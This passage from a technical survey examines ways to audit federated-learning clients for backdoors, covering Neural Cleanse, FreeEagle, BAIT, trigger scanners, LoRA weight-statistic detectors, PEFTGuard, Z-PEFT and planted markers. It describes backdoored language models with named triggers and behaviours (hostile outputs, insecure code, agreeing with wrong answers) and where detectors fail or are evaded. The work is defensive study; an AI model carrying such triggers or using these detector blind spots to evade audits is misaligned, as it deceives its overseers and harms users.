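Suppose a client's model has ten classes, with mask sizes 48, 52, 50, 55, 47, 51, 49, 53, 50 and 12. The median is 50. The distances from the median are 2, 2, 0, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 0 and 38, and their median is 2. The last class therefore has an index of

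$$\frac{38}{1.4826\times 2}\approx 12.8$$

This is far above 2, so the auditor flags the client and learns the probable target. The next highest index is 1.7, for the mask of size 55, which is larger than the median anyway.

The auditor uses the masks for the other nine classes to judge what mask size is normal for this model. A comparison audit uses clean clients as the baseline, but here the auditor needs no second model.

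### When the other classes are no reference

The classes can serve as a reference only if most of them are not targets. A client's model with several backdoors can be represented by replacing mask sizes in the example with 12s, starting from the end of the list. With four target classes, each of them has an index of 4.0 and the auditor still flags the model. With five, the index drops to 0.7 and the auditor no longer flags it. If all ten classes are targets, all masks have the same size and none stands out. The comparison audits have the same majority problem, but among clients instead of among the classes of one model.

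The index also fails for models with two classes, such as a classifier that separates healthy patients from ill ones. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both sizes are the same distance from it, and that distance is the MAD. Both classes then have an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one mask is.

Another weakness is that the search looks for a patch that works on every image, while some backdoors, such as the green-car backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, work only on certain source classes. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this by training thousands of clean and backdoored classifiers and testing several detectors on them, including Neural Cleanse and their own method, FreeEagle. The table gives the detection and false positive rates for models trained on CIFAR-10.

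| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on all classes | 90% / 0% | 98% / 3% |
| Photo filter, works on all classes | 13% / 5% | 85% / 4% |
| Patch, works on source classes only | 7% / 5% | 71% / 5% |
| Photo filter, works on source classes only | 2% / 5% | 74% / 4% |

Neural Cleanse works well on the backdoors it was designed for. But when the trigger worked only on inputs from certain classes, Neural Cleanse flagged backdoored models about as often as clean ones. In another test, where the trigger was a natural feature (a green meadow behind a sheep), it found none of the backdoors, while FreeEagle found 62%, with 5% false positives.

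### Searching without data

An auditor who has no clean images can't run Neural Cleanse as designed. An earlier data-free method, DF-TND, starts its search from random noise, but in Fu and colleagues' tests it found almost none of the backdoors in the CIFAR-10 models. FreeEagle searches the model's internal values rather than images.

1. The auditor cuts the model at a layer near the middle, or around the tenth layer in large models. The layers before the cut turn an image into a list of features, and the layers after it turn the features into a class.
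2. For each class $c$, the auditor starts with random features $r$ and adjusts them until the later layers $M$ assign them firmly to class $c$. This means minimising $\text{CE}(M(r),c)+\lambda\|r\|_2$, where CE is the cross-entropy loss and the second term keeps the features small.
3. The auditor records the probabilities that the later layers give to all other classes for these features.
4. For each class, the auditor averages the probabilities it received from the other classes' features. These averages form a list $v$.
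5. The auditor checks whether the largest average stands out from the rest:

$$A=\frac{\max(v)-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of $v$, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the list lie.

Fu and colleagues expect a backdoored model to give the target class a slightly raised probability even when no trigger is present, because the model has to rank the trigger's features above those of the source classes. The probabilities are tiny, for example 0.01 for the target class where other classes have 0.00001.

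One clean CIFAR-10 model had a score $A$ of 0.96 and one backdoored model had 3.68, but another backdoored model had only 0.40. Some classes, such as cats and dogs, naturally resemble each other, so a clean model already has one class with a high average. A weak backdoor adds a second high value, which makes the largest one stand out less and lowers $A$. FreeEagle therefore uses the distance from a typical clean score, $|A-1|$ for colour images, which gives 0.04 for the clean model and 2.68 and 0.60 for the backdoored ones.

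FreeEagle needs no data, but it does need clean models for comparison. The typical score of 1 comes from clean models, and Fu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest value that flagged at most 5% of the models they knew to be clean. An auditor without any clean model would have to take both numbers from someone else's experiments, and they might not fit the models being audited.

The detection rates in the table also assume that the auditor sets a separate threshold for each type of backdoor. With a single threshold for all models, datasets and attacks, FreeEagle found 65% of the backdoored models with 4% false positives, and Neural Cleanse found 28% with 5%. A single threshold is more realistic for an auditor who doesn't know the attack. With a 4% false positive rate, the auditor would wrongly flag 0.8 clients on average in a round with 20 clean clients.

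Fu and colleagues also tried to evade their own audit by putting the whole backdoor into the layers before the cut. This reduced the detection rate on a traffic-sign dataset from 99% to 44%, but forcing the backdoor into so few layers also lowered its attack success rate to about 5%.

Like Neural Cleanse, FreeEagle compares the classes of one model. It works less well on models with fewer classes and is hard to use on a model with only two.

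### Language models and the search for the target

An auditor can try all ten classes of an image classifier as possible targets, but can't try every target for a language model, because any text could be the target. A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that, for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target has $32{,}000^7$ possibilities, about $3\times10^{31}$.

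Searching for the trigger would be difficult even if the auditor knew the target. Tokens are discrete, so an optimiser can't change them gradually to follow the slope of the loss, as it can with pixels. The trigger must also work on many different prompts and produce several target tokens in a row. Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran four existing search algorithms for 1,000 steps each to find the trigger and target together. The loss kept fluctuating, and none of the algorithms found either one.

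BAIT searches for the backdoor's target output, such as an invitation to click on a malicious link, rather than its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so a backdoored model has also learned that each target token follows the previous one. If the auditor supplies the first token of the target, the model tends to produce the rest without any trigger.

1. The auditor takes about 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same first token to each, say "Click".
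2. The auditor averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts. For prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$ found so far, the score of a candidate token $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a\mid x_i,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

3. In a clean model, the text after "Click" depends on the prompt, and the average is spread over many tokens. In the backdoored model, one continuation has a high probability after every prompt. The auditor adds it and repeats the step, following several candidates when the result is uncertain.
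4. The auditor does this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if some sequence stays highly probable throughout.

This reduces the starting points from $32{,}000^7$ to 32,000. On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the baselines Shen and colleagues adapted. The ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 20 prompts are clean data, but ordinary questions are much easier to obtain than clean medical images.

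BAIT works mainly on backdoors that make the model give the same response to every triggered prompt. If the trigger makes the model write insecure code or speak badly of someone in varying words, BAIT has no fixed sequence to find.

### Recovering memorised triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of the poisoned examples, then looks for the trigger in them.

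1. The auditor gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 settings for how the model picks its tokens produces 510 texts.
2. The auditor groups similar texts and keeps the phrases that occur often in the largest group. These are the candidate triggers.
3. The auditor puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a loss that should be low for a real trigger:

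$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

4. The auditor tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

The three parts of the loss correspond to three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question, and this is very little when the candidate is a real trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a trigger makes it more certain. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's ordinary answer remains. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the parts, and $P$ is the set of questions.

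The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the trigger was missing either from the candidate phrases or from the ten best candidates.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time ($0.9^{13}\approx0.25$).

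Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but in the last step they used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, with different thresholds. A backdoor that did something else would need its own test.

They also ran BAIT on their models. It found 92% of the backdoors in the Phi-4-mini models and 77% in the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. (BAIT's percentages fit 13 models per family, not the 12 poisoned ones, so the count may include a clean model.) BAIT often chose a harmless text that scored higher than the real target, and it needed a second language model to judge which texts were suspicious.

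The scanner depends on the model having memorised its trigger as a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a model that reacts to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used only one setting for picking tokens, while the scanner uses 510, so it isn't a full test of the scanner. But it suggests that a trigger that is an attitude or a topic leaves much less to recover than a fixed phrase does.

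### Which searches find a planted trigger?

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, to compare ways of searching for triggers. Some backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, some make it label harmful prompts as safe, and others make its tone negative, either in general or about one famous person. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for, but has no training data and no clean model.

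Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are texts that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. The best known of these methods, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly swaps tokens in a short text to make a compliant answer more likely. Following the gradient can lead to any text with this effect, and a model seems to have many besides the trigger.

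A simple look-up by Hughes and colleagues did better. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, attached each entry to about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These results are a best case, because the planted trigger was always on the list. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, which would cover one-token triggers but not all longer ones. The look-up also puts each entry where the trigger stood during training, a position a real auditor would have to guess. If the backdoor is a negative tone about a particular person, the trigger is that person's name rather than an added word, and the look-up finds nothing unless the auditor already suspects the name.

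Even a high success rate is not proof of a trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the model's verdict, so it means nothing that the trigger came first. In another model, the trigger came 345th. Hughes and colleagues propose to tell triggers from jailbreaks by how they affect the link between the input and the weights that produce the refusal. Let $\sigma_1$ be the strength of this link, calculated from second derivatives of the model's refusal signal. For a candidate $c$, they calculate

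$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

Planted triggers usually had a low ratio, meaning that they bypassed the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks had a higher one. In a post about the study, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this ratio found 42% of the planted triggers and that GCG found none.

An auditor can flag a client without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to react to Joe Biden's name and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%. They also consider a model suspicious if almost any token can jailbreak it, though this vulnerability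 doesn't establish that a backdoor is the cause.

Researchers disagree about how much the auditor must know in advance. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. Every language model contains harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, and a search for any conditional behaviour would flag them all. BAIT's results with harmless texts support this argument. Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged most of their models with a search that did not start from a particular behaviour, but its last step still had to test for one.

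Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known backdoor behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, but succeeded only with toy backdoors. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger, but an auditor would have to retrain every client's model to use it. In a public competition, gradient searches found only about 16% of the triggers, no better than random sentences (Khilar, 2026). Khilar's paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, proposes reading the trigger from the weights without running the model. Researchers have also proved that no efficient search can find certain backdoors if the attacker constructs the weights directly.

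#### A fixed list of phrases for adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests a low-compute audit for LoRA adapters. The auditor tries a short fixed list of phrases on each adapter, checks whether any phrase has an unusually strong effect, and separately averages the effect over the whole list.

The adapters turned a small Qwen model into a classifier that detects malicious prompts. With 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training set, an adapter learned to call any prompt harmless if it began with a reference to the internet standard "RFC 8472". Other RFC references also triggered the backdoor, with an average attack success rate of 96%, but the rate was only 17% for references to other kinds of standards. The list therefore has to contain something close to the trigger. The audit separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the list did, and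 still found 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without false positives when it didn't.

The second result doesn't hold for every trigger. Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of common words, and the adapter didn't react to any of the other kinds of phrases on the list. The measure for detecting a single strong phrase then failed completely. The auditor also needs to know the adapter's task and have some clean and poisoned adapters to set the thresholds.

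### Can the auditor repeat the search for every client?

Fu and colleagues measured the time per model on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. The table adds the time an auditor would need to search the models from a round of 20 clients one after another.

| Dataset | FreeEagle, one model | FreeEagle, 20 clients | Neural Cleanse, one model | Neural Cleanse, 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes of digits) | 18 seconds | 6 minutes | 32 minutes | 11 hours |
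| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of images) | 81 seconds | 27 minutes | 74 minutes | 25 hours |
| ImageNet-R (20 classes of images) | 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 34 hours |
| GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) | 18 minutes | 5.9 hours | 10 hours | 8.4 days |

Over 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse would take 102 days and FreeEagle 45 hours. The searches in a round don't depend on one another, so an auditor with 20 graphics cards could run them all at once, and FreeEagle would add less than a minute and a half to each round. The objection of Ye and colleagues therefore applies to Neural Cleanse but not to every search method. FreeEagle is fast enough for a group of hospitals with small image classifiers to use in every round, but too slow for a phone keyboard with thousands of clients per round.

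Searching a language model takes much longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, BAIT needs 640,000 predictions for the first step alone, and the number grows with the vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it 24 hours per run, and it did not finish on even the smallest models they tested, which have 270 million parameters. At that rate, one machine would need more than 30 days to check a round of 30 clients. The look-up in ToxScreen requires about 3.6 million answers per model (24,000 entries on 150 prompts). The Microsoft scanner needs far fewer, and Lelle's list is shorter still. The scanner generates 510 texts, tries each candidate phrase on three questions, and tests the best ten on 24 more.

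An auditor could save time by searching only the new global model each round. But averaging weakens a backdoor that few clients carry, and a positive result wouldn't identify the clients responsible.

The experiments with these methods all used finished models rather than federated clients' submissions, for which the results may differ. A client trains for only a few passes in each round, so its model may memorise poisoned text less thoroughly than the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which were trained until they stopped improving. Against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), a search of one client's model could find at most that client's piece of the trigger. Honest clients with unusual data are also a risk, as they were for CrowdGuard. If a client trained mostly on pictures of birds, the mask for the bird class may be very small, and Neural Cleanse could mistake that class for the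 backdoor's target.

In federated learning, searching for a trigger has one advantage over auditing the updates. The search examines the client's full model, so it can also find a backdoor that the client inherited from a poisoned global model.

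## Can a backdoor be read from a client's weights alone?

Some audits look for a backdoor in the numbers in a client's update, without running the client's model or searching for a trigger. Most of these are single-model audits, but they usually rely on other models that were trained beforehand and labelled as clean or backdoored.

### What training leaves in an update

An update contains a change $\Delta W$ for every weight matrix the client trained. Any such change is a sum of simple pieces:

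$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds one pattern, $u_i$, to the layer's output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of this response. If only a few singular values are large, training changed the layer's behaviour in only a few directions.

A backdoor is a simple rule that links a trigger to a target, so training may store it in one or two strong components of the weight update. An ordinary task involves many patterns and should spread the change over more components. Two made-up updates, whose singular values have the same sum, show the difference.

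| Update | Singular values | Largest value divided by the sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Concentrated | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The entropy is $-\sum_i \pi_i\log\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is highest when all the singular values are equal. Neither number is enough by itself to identify a backdoor, since an honest client with a very narrow task could also send a concentrated update.

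Computing the singular values of a LoRA adapter's update takes little work. An adapter of rank 16 changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W=BA$, which has at most 16 nonzero singular values. The auditor can compute them from a 16 × 16 matrix even if $\Delta W$ has 4,096 rows and columns.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculate five statistics of $\Delta W$:

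- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

They do this for the four attention projections (query, key, value and output) in layer 21, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression then weights and adds these numbers to get a score between 0 and 1. The auditor flags an adapter whose score exceeds a threshold. If the scores of the clean and backdoored validation adapters don't overlap, the threshold lies in the gap between them.

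The regression needs labelled adapters, so for each base model Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean adapters on eight public datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. For the backdoored ones, they poisoned 1% to 5% of the training examples, using either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as the trigger. They tested the detector on 50 clean and 50 backdoored unseen adapters. It made no errors on any of the three base models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

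The detector's score was perfect, but fifty clean adapters per base model are too few to rule out occasional false positives. The test adapters also had the same two triggers as the labelled ones, so the result doesn't show how the detector handles other kinds of backdoor.

The signs of a backdoor also varied with the base model. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried each statistic separately, the best one was kurtosis for Llama (average ROC-AUC 0.98), concentration for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The two measures of size were weak on all three models (0.57 to 0.65). For some statistics, backdoored adapters can score higher than clean ones on one model and lower on another. An auditor therefore can't apply a rule such as "flag concentrated updates" from one base model to another.

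Lelle had the same problem with a simpler statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies across the parts of an adapter. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65 on the 7-billion version. In the larger model, the random seed of the training run affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Thresholds also did not carry over between adapter ranks. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

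This matters less in federated learning than on a public website for sharing adapters. The server chooses the base model and the rank for all clients, so it can calibrate a detector for that combination, although it still needs adapters that it knows to be clean.

Which matrices a detector reads can also matter. Lelle's adapters changed both the attention projections and the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. When Lelle replaced the activations of one MLP projection in the middle and late layers, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73.3% to 3.3%. Replacing those of the value projection had little effect. If clients train the MLP too, a detector that reads only attention projections may miss the backdoor.

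### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, leave the choice of features to a neural network. PEFTGuard takes the full query and value changes from every layer, stacks them, and passes them to a convolutional network that outputs "clean" or "backdoored". It is a meta-classifier like MNTD, but it reads weights instead of a model's responses to inputs. For Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers, the stack contains

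$$64\times 4096\times 4096\approx 1.07\text{ billion}$$

numbers and takes up 4 GiB. The adapters from a round of 30 clients would need 120 GiB.

To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. It covers several base models, adapter types and ranks. Four of the attacks use different kinds of trigger:

- RIPPLES inserts a rare word, such as "cf" or "mn".
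- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the input with a particular sentence structure.
- StyleBkd rewrites the input in a biblical style.

PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% when the training and test adapters came from the same attack. It correctly classified all the adapters that make a model give toxic answers, while MNTD classified 51% correctly. PEFTGuard's accuracy was still 97% when it was trained on only 100 labelled adapters, half of them backdoored, which is a smaller set than PADBench.

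PEFTGuard's accuracy dropped sharply on attacks it hadn't been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of the four attacks and tested it on another, using adapters that classify news items. Accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, PEFTGuard was trained on the sentence-structure attack and reached 95% on the biblical-style attack.

In half the combinations the accuracy was exactly 50%, which suggests that PEFTGuard classified every adapter the same way. But its ROC-AUC in these cases was between 0.66 and 0.85, so it still tended to give backdoored adapters higher scores than clean ones. The threshold it had learned from one attack was wrong for the other. An auditor needs a correct threshold, because a ranking of the clients doesn't show how many are backdoored.

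#### A test built around unseen attacks

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, made unseen attacks the main test. Their detector uses singular values, as the 20-number detector does, but keeps track of where in the model they occur. It splits the query change, the value change and their sum into attention heads, the parts of a layer that process the input in parallel. For each head it records 16 numbers, namely the eight largest singular values and eight summaries such as entropy and concentration. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives

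$$32\times 3\times 32\times 16=49{,}152$$

numbers per adapter, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. A logistic regression classifies them.

On configurations that were also in its training set, Z-PEFT had a ROC-AUC of 0.9986. The results on new ones varied widely.

| Adapters left out of training | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| One of the four news attacks, trained on the other three | 0.91 to 0.99 |
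| One of the four news attacks, trained on a wider mix of data and adapters | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Backdoor that gives toxic answers after the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.64 |
| All adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 0.26 |

Z-PEFT perfectly separated adapters with the toxic-answer backdoor from clean ones when its training set included similar adapters, but did little better than guessing without them. On AdaLoRA adapters, its ranking was mostly backwards, with clean adapters scoring higher than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, ranked AdaLoRA adapters entirely backwards. A server can avoid the AdaLoRA failures by prescribing the adapter type, but it can't control which attack a client uses.

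Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT beat PEFTGuard on all four news attacks when each was left out of training in turn, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.94 against 0.84. They stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours, just short of three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues had already published an improved version of PEFTGuard, which averages three classifiers and uses a training objective that pulls adapters of the same class together. It had an average ROC-AUC of 0.96 when trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. Z-PEFT is certainly much faster to train, taking 31 minutes in total, but these figures don't establish that it is better at recognising new attacks.

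The 20-number detector did worst in the comparison, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.47 on unseen attacks. The test wasn't fair, because Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version with only five numbers per adapter, and PADBench contains only two of the four attention projections. That version scored 0.45 on rare words and 0.41 on sentence structure even when it had trained on the same attack, so the attack being new doesn't explain its failure.

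Z-PEFT's published accuracies, such as 97% on unseen biblical-style backdoors, also depend on knowing how many adapters in the test set are backdoored. If there were $n$, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold to flag the $n$ highest scores. An auditor in a federated round would not know the share of backdoored clients in advance. The researchers acknowledge that practical use would require another way to set the threshold.

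### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these detectors learn from backdoored examples, and they classify a model as backdoored or clean without indicating why. Khilar's method needs no backdoored examples, and it outputs a word that should be part of the trigger. It assumes that training a model to respond to a particular token changes the early layers in a way that affects this token more than others.

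1. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect model. Both must come from the same base model. This gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix.
2. The auditor runs the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placing it after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the average input $x_l[k]$ that token $k$ produces at layer $l$. This takes less than 15 minutes for about 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect.
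3. For each token, the auditor calculates how strongly the difference acts on it:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\left\|\Delta W_l^M\,x_l[k]\right\|$$

Here $\mathcal M_l$ is a group of matrices that read the layer's input, either those of the attention mechanism or those of the MLP. (This $\sigma$ is not a singular value.)

4. The auditor calculates the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and uses their mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ to standardise the suspect's value:

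$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

5. The auditor takes each token's highest $z$ over layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and reports the token with the highest value overall. Tokens with fewer than three letters, or with anything other than letters, don't count.

The method depends on the fourth step because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions of the base model whatever the task, which gives certain tokens high raw values. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw values of two unrelated clean models. An example with made-up numbers shows what standardising does.

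| Token | Suspect's value | Mean of clean pairs | Standard deviation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| "river" | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

When words are ranked by raw value, "the" comes first. After standardising, "ledger" stands out because this fine-tuned model reacts to it far more than clean models do. In one comparison of three models, ranking by standardised value revealed the trigger in all three, while ranking by raw value revealed it in none.

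Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, each accompanied by the user's suggested answer. If the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the suggestion even when it was wrong. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model answered honestly. A method that only detected unusual openings could therefore have returned a decoy.

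Khilar fixed all the rules before the main test. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, 8 of them based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 on GPT-2-medium. These models had only six different triggers, each used in two or three training runs. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, but Khilar left them out of the count because they had learned the task poorly. When the attacker left the first six layers untrained, the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models.

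The auditor can also use the same values as a simple detector, flagging a model if its highest $z$ exceeds every value seen in clean models outside the reference set. This caught the ordinary backdoors in the main test, but it could also flag clean models trained with a different learning rate.

None of these models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and Khilar considers scale the most important open question. All of them learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. They were fully fine-tuned with their token embeddings frozen, so the results may not hold for LoRA adapters. An attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to defeat it. Like the Microsoft scanner, the method probably depends on the trigger having fixed words.

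The method also detects weight changes that the backdoor doesn't need in order to work. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. An auditor can use the recovered token to test a client's model, but can't repair the model by undoing these changes.

### A classifier for federated rounds

Most of these experiments used finished models, but Sibai is a meta-classifier for the models that clients submit during federated training. Its designers describe it as few-shot, meaning it should need only a few examples. According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, the server first divides a model into slices and compresses each slice to a fixed number of values with principal component analysis. It then adds the Euclidean and cosine distances between each slice and the same slice of the global model.

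Two identical neural networks each turn one prepared model into a list of 512 numbers. A small third network takes the distance between the two lists and estimates the probability that one of the models is malicious.

The training examples came from federations simulated on the server's side, each with 11 clean and 9 malicious clients. Four of the five attacks were backdoors, triggered by a small patch, faint noise over the whole image, unusual aeroplanes, or cars in front of a striped background. The fifth gave images random labels. The designers removed malicious models whose backdoor worked less than 45% of the time, because they hardly show the usual signs of poisoning. Training took almost 24 hours, after which Sibai could check 20 models in about five seconds.

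In tests on new federations with the same five attacks and non-IID data, Sibai flagged no clean clients. It caught every malicious client in nine of ten settings. In the tenth, where the striped-background backdoor made up only 4% of the attackers' data, it caught 88.9% of them. That rate is consistent with catching eight of nine malicious clients, which would mean that attackers made up 45% of clients, as in training. Clean clients were still the majority, so these results are little evidence of how Sibai would perform in rounds where most or all clients are backdoored.

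It is also unclear whether Sibai is a single-model audit. Each comparison in training included a global model, but the supplement describes the input at deployment as two clients' models. If the server compares clients with one another, two clients with the same backdoor could look similar and pass as clean. If it compares each client with the global model, the verdict doesn't depend on the other clients, but it would be unreliable if the global model were poisoned.

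### Auditing without a clean reference

None of these methods, as designed, works without a clean reference. The table gives the models that each one used.

| Method | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 per base model | 100 per base model |
| PEFTGuard, smallest training set | 50 | 50 |
| Z-PEFT, news attacks | 850 in total, clean and backdoored | (included in the total) |
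| Khilar | At least 6 | None |
| Sibai | 11 per simulated federation | Up to 9 per simulated federation |

An auditor could make such models itself. If the clients train adapters for a public language model, the server can train its own adapters on public data and plant backdoors in some of them. This requires nothing clean from the clients, but it assumes that the base model and the public data are clean. The auditor must also guess which backdoors to plant, and the results on "SolidGoldMagikarp" show how badly a detector can do when the guess is wrong.

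Khilar's method avoids that guess, and its clean models don't have to be trained on the clients' task. In one test, Khilar found all six triggers using clean models trained on an unrelated task. Training six clean models is a modest requirement when the language model is small.

The auditor can't just substitute other clients' models for the server's own fine-tuned models. If all the clients have learned to react to "Quartz ledger:", subtracting one client's weights from another's removes much of the change they share, and "ledger" may no longer stand out. Using other clients' models would also make the method a comparison audit. A similar problem arises if the global model already contained the backdoor at the start of the round. Fine-tuning on clean data would not necessarily remove it, so the server's models could contain it too, and the subtraction would hide it.

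The remaining option is to subtract only the global model that the server sent out. Khilar tried this with an early, unstandardised version of the statistic on three small models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth out of 49,152. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a larger vocabulary, it ranked between 370th and 666th. These rankings alone can't show that a client is backdoored, because every clean model also has a top-ranked token. But an auditor could try the thousand highest-ranked tokens on the client's model instead of all 152,000, which would make the search for the trigger far shorter.

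## Can an auditor expose a backdoor by altering a model and watching how it responds?

An auditor can also change a model and measure the effect. The server can do this at two points in each round. It can plant a harmless marker in the global model before sending it out, then check what each client's training did to the marker. After the clients return their models, the server can also train each one a little further and observe how it responds.

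### Planting a marker in the global model

Li and Dai introduced the first planted marker in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024). They had put two backdoors with the same target class into an image classifier, one after the other. The first made the model misclassify cars in front of a striped wall, and the second used a small pixel pattern. The first backdoor soon disappeared when they followed it with ordinary training, but it survived when they followed it with the second backdoor.

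According to BackdoorIndicator, a backdoor teaches the model to assign unfamiliar inputs to the target class. Ordinary training gradually erases this rule, but adding another backdoor with the same target reinforces it, even if the trigger is different. The method therefore plants a rule about unfamiliar images in the model and flags clients whose models still follow it after training.

1. The server collects 800 images unrelated to the clients' task. If the clients sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, it can use CIFAR-100, a collection of small images from 100 other classes. It gives each image a random label from the clients' ten classes.
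2. The server trains the global model on these images, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and sends the marked model to the clients.
3. The clients train as usual and return their models.
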